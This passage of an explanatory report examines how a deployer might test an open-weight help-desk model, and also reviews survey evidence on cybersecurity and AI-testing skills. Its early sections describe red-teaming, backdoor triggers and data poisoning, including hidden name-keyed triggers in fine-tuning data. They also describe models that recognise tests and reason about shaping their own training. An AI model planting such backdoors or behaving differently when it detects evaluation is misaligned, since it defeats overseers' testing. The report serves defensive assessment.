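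CAISI points out that anyone who hosts an open model can bypass its safeguards entirely, however well it resists jailbreaks. This matters a great deal for misuse by criminals, but less for the insurer's help desk, where customers can only type prompts and have no access to the weights. The insurer should care more about the jailbreak and hijacking results, and ideally about tests of its own installation with its own filters and documents.

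The natural candidate to run those tests is a penetration tester, a security specialist who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. Penetration testers have the right habits of mind and will understand hijacking quickly, since it resembles older attacks that hide commands in data. But they can usually tell when an attack has worked, because it produces a password or a file that should have been out of reach. If an attack makes a model give subtly wrong advice about a disability claim, only someone who knows disability claims will recognise that it worked, so red-teaming a help desk probably takes at least two people working together.

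### Testing again after a change

The insurer will probably want to fine-tune the model on past help-desk conversations and compress it. Either change can weaken the model's safeguards, so the insurer has to test it again.

CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. The two published scores that CAISI reproduced, for science and mathematics, also show that the compressed model was about as capable as the original, but they don't show whether it refused the same requests. CAISI tested refusals separately, on the compressed version, so a deployer who compresses the model further can't assume that those results still hold.

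Fine-tuning can have stranger effects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird's name with one that had gone out of use since 1838. The model then answered as if it were somebody from the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

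Training data can also be harmful without looking alarming. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on examples of risky financial advice, it became misaligned, giving answers that showed harmful aims or attitudes whatever the prompt. An insurer's old help-desk conversations are unlikely to be as bad as a dataset made for the purpose, but they may well include some careless advice.

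If the staff retested only the task for which the insurer fine-tuned the model, they would miss changes of this kind. They also have to repeat the general tests and the red-teaming for every new version. Software can rerun the old prompts cheaply, but it is expensive to pay people to read the new answers and look for failures that nobody thought of the first time.

### Why random tests miss a backdoor

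Random test prompts rarely reveal a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger. If a fraction *q* of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of *n* random prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is roughly *n* × *q* when that product is small. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the chance that it appears in 300 random prompts is 0.03%. The insurer would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

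Even that is optimistic, because an attacker can choose a trigger that no customer would ever type, such as a string of ten random lower-case letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings (26^10), and a tester who tried a million every second would need almost four and a half years to try them all. The tester would also have to know that the trigger was ten letters long, and that it was a string of letters rather than a name or a topic.

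The insurer's 300 clean answers are still good evidence about ordinary customers, and the failure rate on their questions may be below 1%. But whoever planted the backdoor decides when to use it and will not be asking ordinary questions.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

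The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Much of the text used to train models comes from the public web, where many people can add a few hundred pages.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, so the researchers also tested a more realistic threat. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it usually refused them when given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester whose guess was nearly right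 would probably have seen nothing unusual.

In another experiment, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. More training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. The insurer's own fine-tuning might therefore weaken a backdoor in the model it downloaded, but the insurer couldn't count on that, and couldn't measure the effect without knowing the trigger.

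These models are small compared with the leading open models of 2026, and the experiments don't show how often anyone does this in practice. They suggest, though, that a large model from a reputable developer isn't safe merely because of its size. Testing a model's behaviour can't currently establish that it has no backdoor. A test can find a backdoor if the tester is lucky or has a good idea of what to look for, but a clean result is very weak evidence that there isn't one. Scanners that search inside a model may improve the chances of finding one.

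Restricting what a model can access limits the damage, as it does with a malicious file. If the help-desk model can read policy documents but can't open customer records or send email, an attacker can do much less with a backdoor.

### Poisoned data that looks harmless

An organisation might try to avoid the problem by checking the training data instead. It usually can't do this for the original model, because the developer keeps the data secret. It can check the data it uses for its own fine-tuning. If a dataset comes from an outside supplier, a sensible precaution would be to train a trial copy of the model on that dataset alone and see whether the copy misbehaves. In a November 2026 study, Clarke and colleagues show how this could go wrong.

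Most of their experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, none of which contained any German. When they fine-tuned a second copy on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users by a copy with no German instruction. After training on this mixture, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

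When the researchers trained the model on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken, it still gave no German answers, so the extra training time doesn't explain the result. The effect also disappeared when they removed the names from the prompts.

The researchers hypothesise that the training data has to let the model distinguish between two possible causes. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can link the hidden German habit to either one. It tends to link the habit to the task, which is more prominent, and ordinary conversation has no number task to trigger it. The clean lists have the same task without the habit, so the name becomes the better predictor, and it can turn up in any conversation. The researchers expressed this hypothesis as a simple statistical model, and its curves have the same general shape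 as their results.

Answering Michael in German is harmless, but a smaller effect of the same kind appeared with misalignment. In this experiment, the poisoned examples showed the model gaming the criteria for minor tasks when instructed to care only about passing the grading script. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions at the point in each training run where the rate under that instruction was highest.

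| Training | With the instruction | With a normal instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | Similar |
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% | Similar |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

A tester who tried the poisoned examples alone would have seen a rise of about two percentage points and might reasonably have dismissed it. A tester who used the final model with a normal instruction would have seen even less. But an instruction that only resembled the original brought out misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. Similar instructions are therefore worth trying, though testers can't rely on them, because near misses revealed nothing in the Llama experiment.

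The study is limited because the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, worked with small models and, with a few exceptions, fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the number lists with general instructions, the German answers stopped. Such a resemblance could easily arise by accident, though, for example if an insurer mixed a supplier's help-desk conversations with its own. The safest course is to test the model trained on the full mixture, though the test has to include the right trigger.

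### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it will in service, but that assumption is getting weaker. Evaluators use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model picks up on signs that it is being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from showing almost no evaluation awareness to showing nearly as much as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that the test scenario was probably fictional.

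Evaluators can search the reasoning text for remarks like that, and whoever hosts an open model can see all of it. But the Network warns that a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and researchers don't yet know how to measure this. The insurer can reduce these signs by using real customer questions, with the names removed, instead of invented ones. Red-teamers have more trouble doing so, because an attempt to provoke serious misbehaviour nearly always looks staged.

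Apollo Research, a safety lab that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect its later training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For instance, it might consider that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests and had not tried to provoke it. Some of the tests did not mention training.

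They worry because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and act on them afterwards. They saw no sign of that in GLM-5.3, which seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, and the behaviour was only occasional. For a help desk, this is a much more remote concern than wrong answers about flood cover.

It does limit what a deployer can find out. Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators need to study this kind of reasoning during training, not only in the finished model. Z.ai could let evaluators do that, but an insurer that downloads GLM-5.3 has only the finished weights, so it couldn't do this work even if it hired the two researchers.

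## How large is the general cybersecurity skills gap?

For years, ISC2, the largest membership body for cybersecurity professionals, estimated that the world was short of several million cybersecurity workers. ISC2, which surveys the profession annually, put the gap at about 4.8 million people in 2024 and then stopped publishing an estimate. Other measures give much smaller numbers, and some people doubt that there is a general shortage at all.

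### How ISC2 calculated the gap

ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) reports a workforce of 5,468,173 people and a gap of 4,763,963. Together they total 10.2 million, although the rounded figures of 5.5 million and 4.8 million add up to 10.3 million. The last few digits are not reliable, since the study's charts differ from its text by 11,000 workers in one case and 1,000 in the other.

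Need here means the staff that respondents say their organisations require to be properly secure. Besides subtracting the current workforce, the formula in the study's appendix allows for a year of recruitment:

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose a country's employers want 1,000 security staff over the next year and have 700 now, a simple gap of 300. If 80 people join the profession during the year and 30 leave, the workforce grows to 750, and this formula gives a gap of 250. The published number is therefore closer to a forecast of how many people will still be missing in a year. ISC2 stresses that it is not a count of job openings.

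In April and May 2024, ISC2 and the research firm Forrester ran an online survey of 15,852 people responsible for security at their workplaces. To estimate the number of security workers in the United States, ISC2 combined the staff numbers that respondents gave with official counts of businesses of each size. For example, if firms with 100 to 249 employees had two security staff on average and there were 50,000 such firms, they would account for 100,000 workers. ISC2 also used adjusted figures from outside sources and trends from earlier years. It then used the American result as the baseline for the rest of the world, because most countries have no reliable outside estimate.

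### What the 4.8 million includes

The biggest problem with the global figure is that ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce estimate because it had no reliable data on them.

| Region | Workforce | Gap | Gap as a share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1,455,000 | 543,000 | 37% |
| Europe | 1,300,000 | 392,000 | 30% |
| Latin America | 1,274,000 | 328,000 | 26% |
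| Middle East and Africa | 431,000 | 125,000 | 29% |
| Asia-Pacific | 997,000 (without China and India) | 3,375,000 (with China and India) | Not comparable |

Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* reported that the workforce had to grow by 87%. That percentage divides a gap that includes China and India by a workforce that excludes them. Outside Asia-Pacific, the same data imply that the workforce had to grow by 31%, which is still a lot of people.

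The evidence is weakest for Asia-Pacific, which accounts for 71% of the global gap and about nine-tenths of the 19% increase between 2023 and 2024. Only about 7% of the survey's respondents were in China or India, and ISC2 could not count the workforce in either country. The formula for the gap subtracts the current workforce, and ISC2 does not explain how it applied the formula to these two countries.

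The meaning of "need" is a problem in every region. Respondents work in security, and most people in busy departments would like more colleagues. ISC2 also treats an organisation's need as the same whether or not it has the money to hire. In North America in 2024, the workforce shrank by 2.7% and the gap grew by 4%. By this method, laying off security staff increases the shortage if the remaining staff still think the jobs need doing. They may well be right, but readers will probably take "shortage" to mean that employers are trying to hire.

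It is also unclear who counts as a cybersecurity worker. About a third of ISC2's respondents spent less than half of their working week on security. If the wider workforce is similar, its 5.5 million people do far less security work than 5.5 million full-time staff would, and employers could close some of the gap by letting existing staff spend more time on security.

### Why ISC2 dropped the estimate

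The next edition, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), gives no estimate of the global gap. ISC2 says it left the estimate out because respondents in both 2024 and 2025 prioritized the need for critical skills over the need for more people. It does not mention any fault in the old method.

Staffing had improved a little by 2025. The share of respondents who said their team had the right number of people rose from 30% to 34%, and the share who said it had too many doubled to 4%. That leaves about 62% who reported a shortage, down from 67% the year before. Since this is still a majority, the missing estimate isn't evidence that the gap has closed.

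The figures below are from the 2025 edition of ISC2's workforce study, for which ISC2 surveyed 16,029 people online in July and August 2025. ISC2 (2026) announced the next edition on 9 December 2026.

Of those respondents, 23% said their team had critical skills needs and a further 36% said it had significant ones, for a total of 59%, up from 44% in 2024. Some level of need was reported by 95%, but that figure is not very informative because nearly any team can name a skill it would like more of.

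The jump from 44% to 59% is suspiciously fast, since security staff are unlikely to have lost their skills in a year. Their jobs may have changed, as AI was the skill that respondents most often said their teams needed. Some of the rise may also reflect a different mix of countries, because Americans made up 46% of the sample in 2024 and 34% in 2025. The share probably did rise, but the size of the increase is doubtful.

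ISC2 also asked what caused the skills needs. Respondents could pick several answers, so the percentages overlap.

| Cause of skills needs, 2025 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cannot find people with the skills | 30% |
| No budget to hire enough people | 29% |
| Struggle to keep people with sought-after skills | 23% |
| IT adopts new technology before the organisation has the skills to secure it | 21% |
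| Can find the people but cannot afford them | 10% |

The first two causes are effectively tied. In 2024 the same two answers scored 30% and 33%, so neither has clearly become the main one. They call for different remedies. More training courses would eventually help employers that can't find skilled people, but would do little for those with no money to hire anyone, except perhaps by bringing wages down.

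The fourth cause fits open models best, because a development team can download a model in an afternoon, long before the security department has anyone who knows how to check it.

### What other surveys found

*The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 people worldwide by the training company SANS and its certification arm, GIAC. In the survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills to defend against current threats. SANS argues that the main problem is what existing staff don't know, and that headcount matters less.

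SANS sells courses, GIAC sells exams, and ISC2 sells certificates and training, so all three benefit if employers decide that their staff need more qualifications. That is a reason to look for similar results from sources without that financial interest.

For the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), the research company Ipsos telephoned representative samples of businesses, charities and public bodies between July and November 2024. This sampling avoids one weakness of the ISC2 survey, which reaches mainly people who already have a security job. Ipsos asked whoever was responsible for security how confident they would be in carrying out particular tasks. It counted an organisation as having a skills gap if that person lacked confidence in at least one task and the organisation hadn't outsourced it.

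By this test, 49% of businesses had a gap in basic skills, such as setting up a firewall or removing malware, compared with 13% of businesses with at least 250 employees. The basic gap is therefore mostly a problem for small firms that have no security specialist and may not need a full-time one.

Size makes much less difference for advanced skills, where 30% of all businesses and 25% of large ones had a gap. These skills include penetration testing, forensic analysis after a breach and interpreting malicious code. Ipsos counted a gap only where the organisation considered the skill at least somewhat important. An organisation needs to be able to interpret malicious code to decide whether a scanner's alarm about a model file is real. Among large businesses, 15% thought this work mattered, had not outsourced it and were not confident they could do it.

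These questions measure confidence, so they don't reveal a gap when someone is wrongly confident. Outsourcing doesn't entirely solve the problem, because someone who can't do a task often can't tell whether another person has done it well. Of the businesses that outsourced some of their security, 23% were not confident that they could judge whether the supplier was good value.

Several surveys also link missing skills to breaches. SANS reports that 27% of organisations had suffered a breach tied directly to a gap in capability. In ISC2's 2024 study, 17% of the people willing to answer said their organisation had suffered a serious breach in the past year, compared with 22% at organisations with skills gaps. Missing skills plausibly contribute to breaches, but part of the link may exist because breaches reveal skills gaps.

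### The UK's yearly gap

The UK government also publishes a "workforce gap", which it defines as the net shortfall in the number of people entering the profession in a single year. ISC2 instead tried to count the total shortage of workers.

The government estimated that the cybersecurity workforce was 136,800 people at the end of 2023. During 2024, about 11,700 people joined: 6,000 graduates, 600 apprentices, 2,500 people who had retrained and 2,600 who moved from related jobs. About 5,500 left, which brought the workforce to 143,000 at the end of 2024, an increase of 5%. The latest estimate of the yearly gap, the number of additional entrants employers would have needed, is 3,800, or less than 3% of the workforce.

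This is much smaller than ISC2's 30% for Europe, but both figures could be right because yearly shortfalls can add up. A country that falls 4,000 people short every year for ten years would have a backlog of 40,000, unless demand changes.

Estimates also depend on which jobs count as cybersecurity. The UK's official labour force survey found 69,900 people in jobs coded as cybersecurity professional, about half the government's total. The government argues that many security workers have jobs that the survey codes as programming or consultancy. That seems likely, but if counts of the existing workforce can differ by a factor of two in a country with good statistics, estimates of the worldwide shortage are bound to be rough.

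The yearly gap was 11,100 in the 2023 report and has since fallen by about two-thirds. The number of cybersecurity graduates has grown quickly, but the government also attributes the fall to slowing demand. When employers stop trying to recruit, the gap shrinks without any organisation becoming better protected.

### Is there really a shortage?

A fall in job advertisements may suggest that the shortage is overstated. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from an American recruitment company, counts 235,786 cybersecurity job postings in the United States from January to September 2026. That was 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, and the lowest figure in the four years that CyberSN has tracked.

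The size of the fall in job postings depends heavily on the comparison year. The nine-month totals were 273,498 in 2023, 244,911 in 2024 and 320,210 in 2025, and the 2026 figure is less than 4% below that of 2024. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that CyberSN's researchers said they could not tell whether employers wanted fewer security staff or 2025 had been an unusually strong year. The three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, so demand seems to have settled at a lower level. Either way, these numbers offer little evidence that employers urgently want hundreds of thousands more security workers.

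Job postings fell from 2025 levels in nine of the ten kinds of security work that CyberSN tracks, and rose only for research roles. Postings for penetration testers, who are natural candidates for red-teaming a model, dropped by 26.6% between the second and third quarters of 2026, though a single quarter's change may not mean much.

The British figures go back further and include pay. In the table, "core" jobs are those whose main function is security, and the figures for job advertisements and pay are from the year before each report.

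| | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly workforce gap | 11,100 | 3,500 | 3,800 |
| Core security jobs advertised | About 71,000 | 48,492 | 32,370 |
| Pay above that of other IT jobs | 33% | 25% | 12% |

Core postings fell by about a third in both 2023 and 2024, to less than half their 2022 level. Only 17% of them were open to people with less than a year's experience.

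The pay row is arguably better evidence than the postings. Economists usually speak of a shortage when employers can't fill jobs at the going wage, and they expect those employers to bid up pay. In Britain, the extra pay for security work shrank instead. This evidence is imperfect because the government changed how it collects advertised salaries and pay elsewhere in IT rose over the period. But recruitment agents gave Ipsos a similar account, and one said that very good people were looking for work. Security companies also reported fewer hard-to-fill vacancies.

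People who believe the shortage is real reply that job postings measure hiring budgets, not need. A hospital with a hiring freeze advertises no jobs, however exposed its systems are. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported a hiring freeze in their security department, and 33% of organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. There is also good reason to think budgets are too low. When a company loses its customers' data, the customers bear part of the cost, so the company has an incentive to spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

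Postings aren't a reliable guide to employment either. The number of people in British jobs coded as cybersecurity professional rose 20%, from 58,200 in the year to September 2023 to 69,900 in the year to September 2024. Over roughly the same period, core job postings fell by a third. Survey error may account for some of the rise in employment, but employment is unlikely to have collapsed along with postings. Employers also advertise to replace people who leave, so postings can fall because fewer people are leaving. Recruitment agents said candidates had become more hesitant to change jobs, although measured turnover in the security industry hardly changed.

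The reply is a good argument that organisations have fewer security staff than they should, but it is weaker support for the 4.8 million figure. If no employer plans to pay for most of the missing workers, training another few million people would leave many of them unemployed. That part of the gap is due to a lack of money, or of willingness to spend it.

Both sides can accept most of the British evidence, which shows the workforce gap narrowing as vacancies became easier to fill, but the skills gap widening. The share of security companies whose existing staff lacked technical skills that the business needed rose from 18% in the 2021 report to 28% in the 2025 one. And 46% said that applicants' lack of technical skills had affected their business goals, a figure that has barely changed since 2020 despite the larger supply of candidates. An employer can probably fill a general security post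 more easily than in 2022, but is no more likely to find applicants with the particular skill it wants.

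## How many organisations can assess an open model themselves?

Nobody seems to know, because no published survey appears to have asked organisations whether their staff can assess an open-weight model. Many surveys ask about "AI skills", and a few ask whether an organisation has tested the AI it uses. This evidence is indirect, and most of it doesn't measure the ability to test a model.

### Three meanings of "AI skills"

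The insurer with the help-desk model might want people with AI skills for quite different jobs.

| Meaning | Example at the insurer | Use in assessing an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for security work | An AI tool sorts the day's security alerts | Very little |
| Securing systems that contain AI | Staff limit which customer records the help-desk model can open | Covers isolation and most of the file checks |
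| Testing a model itself | Staff estimate how often the model gives wrong answers about cover | Covers the model's behaviour |

The last two overlap, because someone who tries to hijack the help-desk model is testing both its security and its behaviour. The first has little to do with either, since an analyst can use an AI tool every day without learning why 300 clean answers are weak evidence. Some surveys also count the ability to stop attackers who use AI, for example to write phishing emails, which needn't involve the organisation's own models.

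### What security staff say they need

In ISC2's 2025 survey of about 16,000 security staff, 41% named AI as a skill their team needed, ahead of cloud security at 36%. ISC2 has a commercial interest in a high number, and respondents could have meant AI in any of the three senses. Answers to a separate question, about which AI skills security professionals most need, give some idea of what they meant. The last column is an interpretation of each answer, not ISC2's label.

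| AI skill | Share choosing it | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI in threat detection and response | 42% | Using AI |
| AI in threat modelling and risk assessment | 39% | Using AI |
| Defending AI models from attack | 35% | Securing AI systems |
| Securing AI in cloud and edge deployments | 31% | Securing AI systems |
| AI governance and policy | 30% | Securing AI systems, loosely |
| Data integrity and privacy in AI | 30% | Securing AI systems |
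| AI regulatory compliance | 29% | Securing AI systems, loosely |

The two most popular answers are about using AI, and none of the seven is about testing how a model behaves. "Defending AI models from attack" is the closest of the seven, since a team that wants to defend a model would sensibly attack it first. ISC2 also found that 22% of respondents were learning to audit the security and integrity of AI systems. That is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many of them can already do it.

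Hiring managers seem less concerned about AI skills than other professionals are. When ISC2 asked hiring managers which technical skills they prioritised in recruitment, 27% chose AI and 29% chose cloud security. Among other professionals, 44% thought AI skills were in high demand. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it is a reason not to treat the 41% as a count of teams trying to hire an AI specialist. Slow hiring would also help to explain why 21% of ISC2's respondents blamed their skills needs on IT adopting technology before anyone could secure it.

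### What employers advertise for

Job adverts show which skills employers want when they have money to hire. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that 28.5% of cybersecurity adverts in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% in the same months a year earlier. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group that Cisco founded in 2024 with nine other companies, produced the figures using data from two of its members, Cornerstone and Indeed.

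*Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) lists five skills that recur in these adverts: Python, prompt and context engineering (writing a model's instructions and choosing what information it receives), AI security, agent orchestration (getting several AI agents to work together) and machine learning operations (keeping models running in live service). Somebody with all five could set up and run a test of an open model, but none of these skills involves deciding what to test or what the results mean.

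The doubling is also weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. A company has no reason to advertise for people who can test models if its staff can already do it, and it won't advertise if it doesn't know it needs the skill. Some of the growth may also come from fashion in how employers write adverts. The consortium found that the number of adverts for "ethical reasoning" rose by 533% in a year, and the work itself probably didn't change that much.

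Pay is usually better evidence of scarcity. In the United States, the median advertised pay for security jobs that required AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all security jobs. The skills could be scarce, or employers could be asking for them mainly in senior jobs, and comparing medians can't separate the two explanations.

Cisco also asked 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets which abilities were hardest to find in entry-level candidates. Experience with AI agents came first at 49%, followed by technical depth in ordinary cybersecurity at 48% and human skills at 45%. The leaders apparently find all three about equally hard to find, so these answers are poor evidence of a special shortage of AI skills.

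The consortium's members include Microsoft, Google and IBM, which all sell AI products and gain if employers believe that AI is changing every job. The advert counts are probably sound, because they come from recruitment data rather than opinions. The consortium reports that demand in the G7 grew by 9.5% in the six months to March, but CyberSN found that American security postings fell by 26% in 2026. The two figures cover different countries and months, and the share of AI adverts could rise under either trend.

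Adverts for people whose main job is to test models seem to be rare, though the consortium did not count them separately. The nearest role it describes is the AI forensics expert, who uses training data and records of prompts to investigate AI systems after they fail or cause harm. The job title "digital forensics analyst" grew by 453%, faster than any other, but the total is still small and the title is much older than the AI work. *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA* (Villamil, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the industry analyst Jon Oltsik was still describing AI penetration testers as people organisations will need.

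### The 97% figure from Britain

Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025*, carried out for the UK government, found that 97% of respondents "identified at least one skills gap in the AI labour market". The consultancy's own summary, *Growing AI Skills Gap Across UK Workforce* (2026), describes this as 97% of organisations "reporting at least one gap", which sounds as if nearly every organisation lacked skills among its own staff.

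The original wording is about the market, so a company with many experts could still report that programmers are hard to find. The survey's other results support this reading. In the breakdown of gaps, 60% of respondents chose understanding of AI concepts and algorithms, which is a technical skill, but only 57% of businesses reported a technical skills gap. These figures can't both come from the same question, so the 57% probably refers to the businesses' own staff and is the better measure of what organisations lack. Only 28% said that their employees' lack of technical skills had stopped them from meeting business goals, down from 35% in 2020.

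The sample is also small and unusual. Gardiner & Theobald sent the survey to 3,940 organisations in January 2025 and received 119 replies, a response rate of 3%. Organisations that struggle to hire had more reason to reply. About four-fifths of the respondents have fewer than 50 employees, and two-thirds develop AI products for sale. The other 41 build AI for their own use or buy it from others, so they are the most like a hospital or an insurer with a downloaded model.

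Gardiner & Theobald's survey results list eight technical skills, none of which is security or model testing. Statistics, which a tester needs, comes under data analytics, where 36% of respondents saw a gap. Respondents couldn't use this list to report a shortage of model testers, so the survey isn't evidence for or against one.

Broader figures are even less useful. The 2025 Nash Squared *Digital Leadership Report*, which the UK government cites, found that 51% of technology leaders reported a shortage of AI skills. Those skills could be anything from training new models to writing better prompts. Nash Squared is also a recruitment company, so it may have a commercial interest in reporting shortages.

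### Securing systems that contain AI

Survey questions about the security of AI systems are more relevant here. In 2024, the technology publisher O'Reilly, which also sells training, asked more than 1,300 IT professionals where they saw a shortage of security skills. According to SecureWorld (2024), 33.9% named AI security, particularly weaknesses such as prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. More respondents, 38.9%, named cloud security. These answers are two years old and predate most of today's agents and open models.

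*Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an O'Reilly survey of 209 security professionals, conducted in September 2026. Only 11% listed prompt injection among their main concerns, while 49% were worried about employees leaking data through commercial AI tools. The survey measured worry and not ability, but a department that isn't worried about hijacked models is unlikely to hire somebody to test for them.

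The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* from the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, found that 57% of organisations had a capacity gap in security and risk management. SecurityBrief Asia specifies that this question was about AI security, and adds that 57% also had a gap in running and monitoring AI, while 40% were understaffed in cybersecurity and compliance generally. More organisations therefore reported a gap in AI security than in general security staff, which is some evidence that the two shortages are separate, although respondents may have understood "capacity gap" and "understaffed" differently.

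Many security chiefs seem to agree that they lack expertise. The security company Pentera surveyed 300 chief information security officers and other senior security leaders in the United States about the main obstacles to securing their AI systems. Half cited a lack of internal expertise, 48% poor visibility of where their organisation uses AI, and 36% a lack of suitable tools. Only 17% cited budget. A Pentera employee reported the results in The Hacker News and described skills, not budget, as the primary barrier.

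This result is clearer than ISC2's, where a lack of skilled candidates and a lack of money were almost tied. But ISC2 asked a different question, about skills needs of every kind. "Lack of internal expertise" also doesn't explain why the expertise is missing. A company may have no AI security specialist because none exists, because it won't pay the going rate, or because it has never tried to hire one. Some of the 50% may therefore have reported a budget problem as a skills problem.

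The security company Darktrace found the same order when it asked about obstacles to defending against AI-powered threats, but the average scores were close, at 3.26 for insufficient knowledge of AI and 3.09 for insufficient budget. These results don't rule out a lack of money as a cause. Defending against attackers who use AI is also a different problem from assessing an open model.

In 2026, PwC, which sells security consulting, found that security leaders felt least able to handle attacks on AI systems (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*). This fits Pentera's result, but both are about protecting AI systems. A leader could feel ready for an attack on the help-desk model and still not know how often it misstates a policy.

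### Teams and owners

Few organisations have a dedicated AI security team. The technology company SandboxAQ surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and the EU, and 10% said they had one, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*. If the sample were 100 people chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. The sample probably wasn't random, so the uncertainty is greater.

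Having a dedicated AI security team isn't a good measure of whether an organisation can assess a model. An organisation without one might still have a capable engineer and a claims manager who could test a help-desk model together. A dedicated team might also spend all its time on passwords and access rights for AI agents, which were one of the main subjects of SandboxAQ's report.

Even capable staff won't assess a model if nobody has made it their job. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that he ran with Sounil Yu. The CISO or central security leadership was mainly accountable for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't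 decided who was responsible.

Together these two groups make up about a quarter of the sample. Respondents in the second group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to have no dedicated control for any AI asset. This doesn't prove that appointing an owner leads to controls, because an organisation that takes AI security seriously will probably appoint an owner and also put controls in place.

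### Who has tested anything?

Three surveys cover what organisations have done, which is better evidence than what they say they need. *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* gives the results of the first, by IANS, which advises security chiefs. The second is SandboxAQ's. The third is the 2026 SANS AI survey, sponsored by the security company Backslash, and Bromiley (2026) describes its results in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*.

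| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS, first half of 2026 | 113 CISOs | Had tested their AI systems in some way | 29% |
| SandboxAQ | More than 100 senior security leaders | Had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment | 28% |
| SANS, July 2026 | 536 security and IT practitioners | Carried out AI security assessments and penetration tests | 30% |

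IANS reported the first figure the other way round, as 71% who hadn't tested their AI systems at all. This is the closest available figure to the question, but it comes from a small sample of 113 people. If we again assume random selection, the true share of non-testers could be between 62% and 79%.

The figures in the table probably agree by coincidence, so they are weak evidence that about three in ten organisations can test a model. If only 29% had done any testing, the share with a "full" assessment should be well below that. The SANS figure may also be too low. The shares for the four governance activities SANS published add up to 91%, which suggests that each respondent could name only one, and some of those who named another activity may also test models.

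None of the surveys separates open models from AI that an organisation buys as a service. They also don't show who did the testing, so a company that hired consultants would count as having tested even if its own staff couldn't have done it. But some of the 71% might be able to test a model and have never been asked to. The share of organisations that can test a model themselves could therefore be higher or lower than 29%.

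A penetration test can show that outsiders can't reach customer records through the help-desk model, but it may not show whether the model gives customers wrong answers about their cover. Fewer organisations must have tested for errors like this than have run any kind of test, but no survey shows how many fewer.

Record-keeping appears to be much more common than testing. Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap* describes a survey in which 83% of organisations said they documented the origins of their foundation models, the general-purpose models they build on, but 30% had no formal monitoring of models in live service. Documentation takes fewer specialised skills than testing, and a record can contain very little, as Erfan and colleagues found with AI bills of materials.

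### How security teams judge their own AI tools

The SANS survey is mostly about using AI for security work, but it contains a useful clue about testing ability. Security teams already have to judge whether their own AI tools work, in a field they know well. Bromiley reports which measures they use:

- 45% track the time and money saved by reducing manual work.
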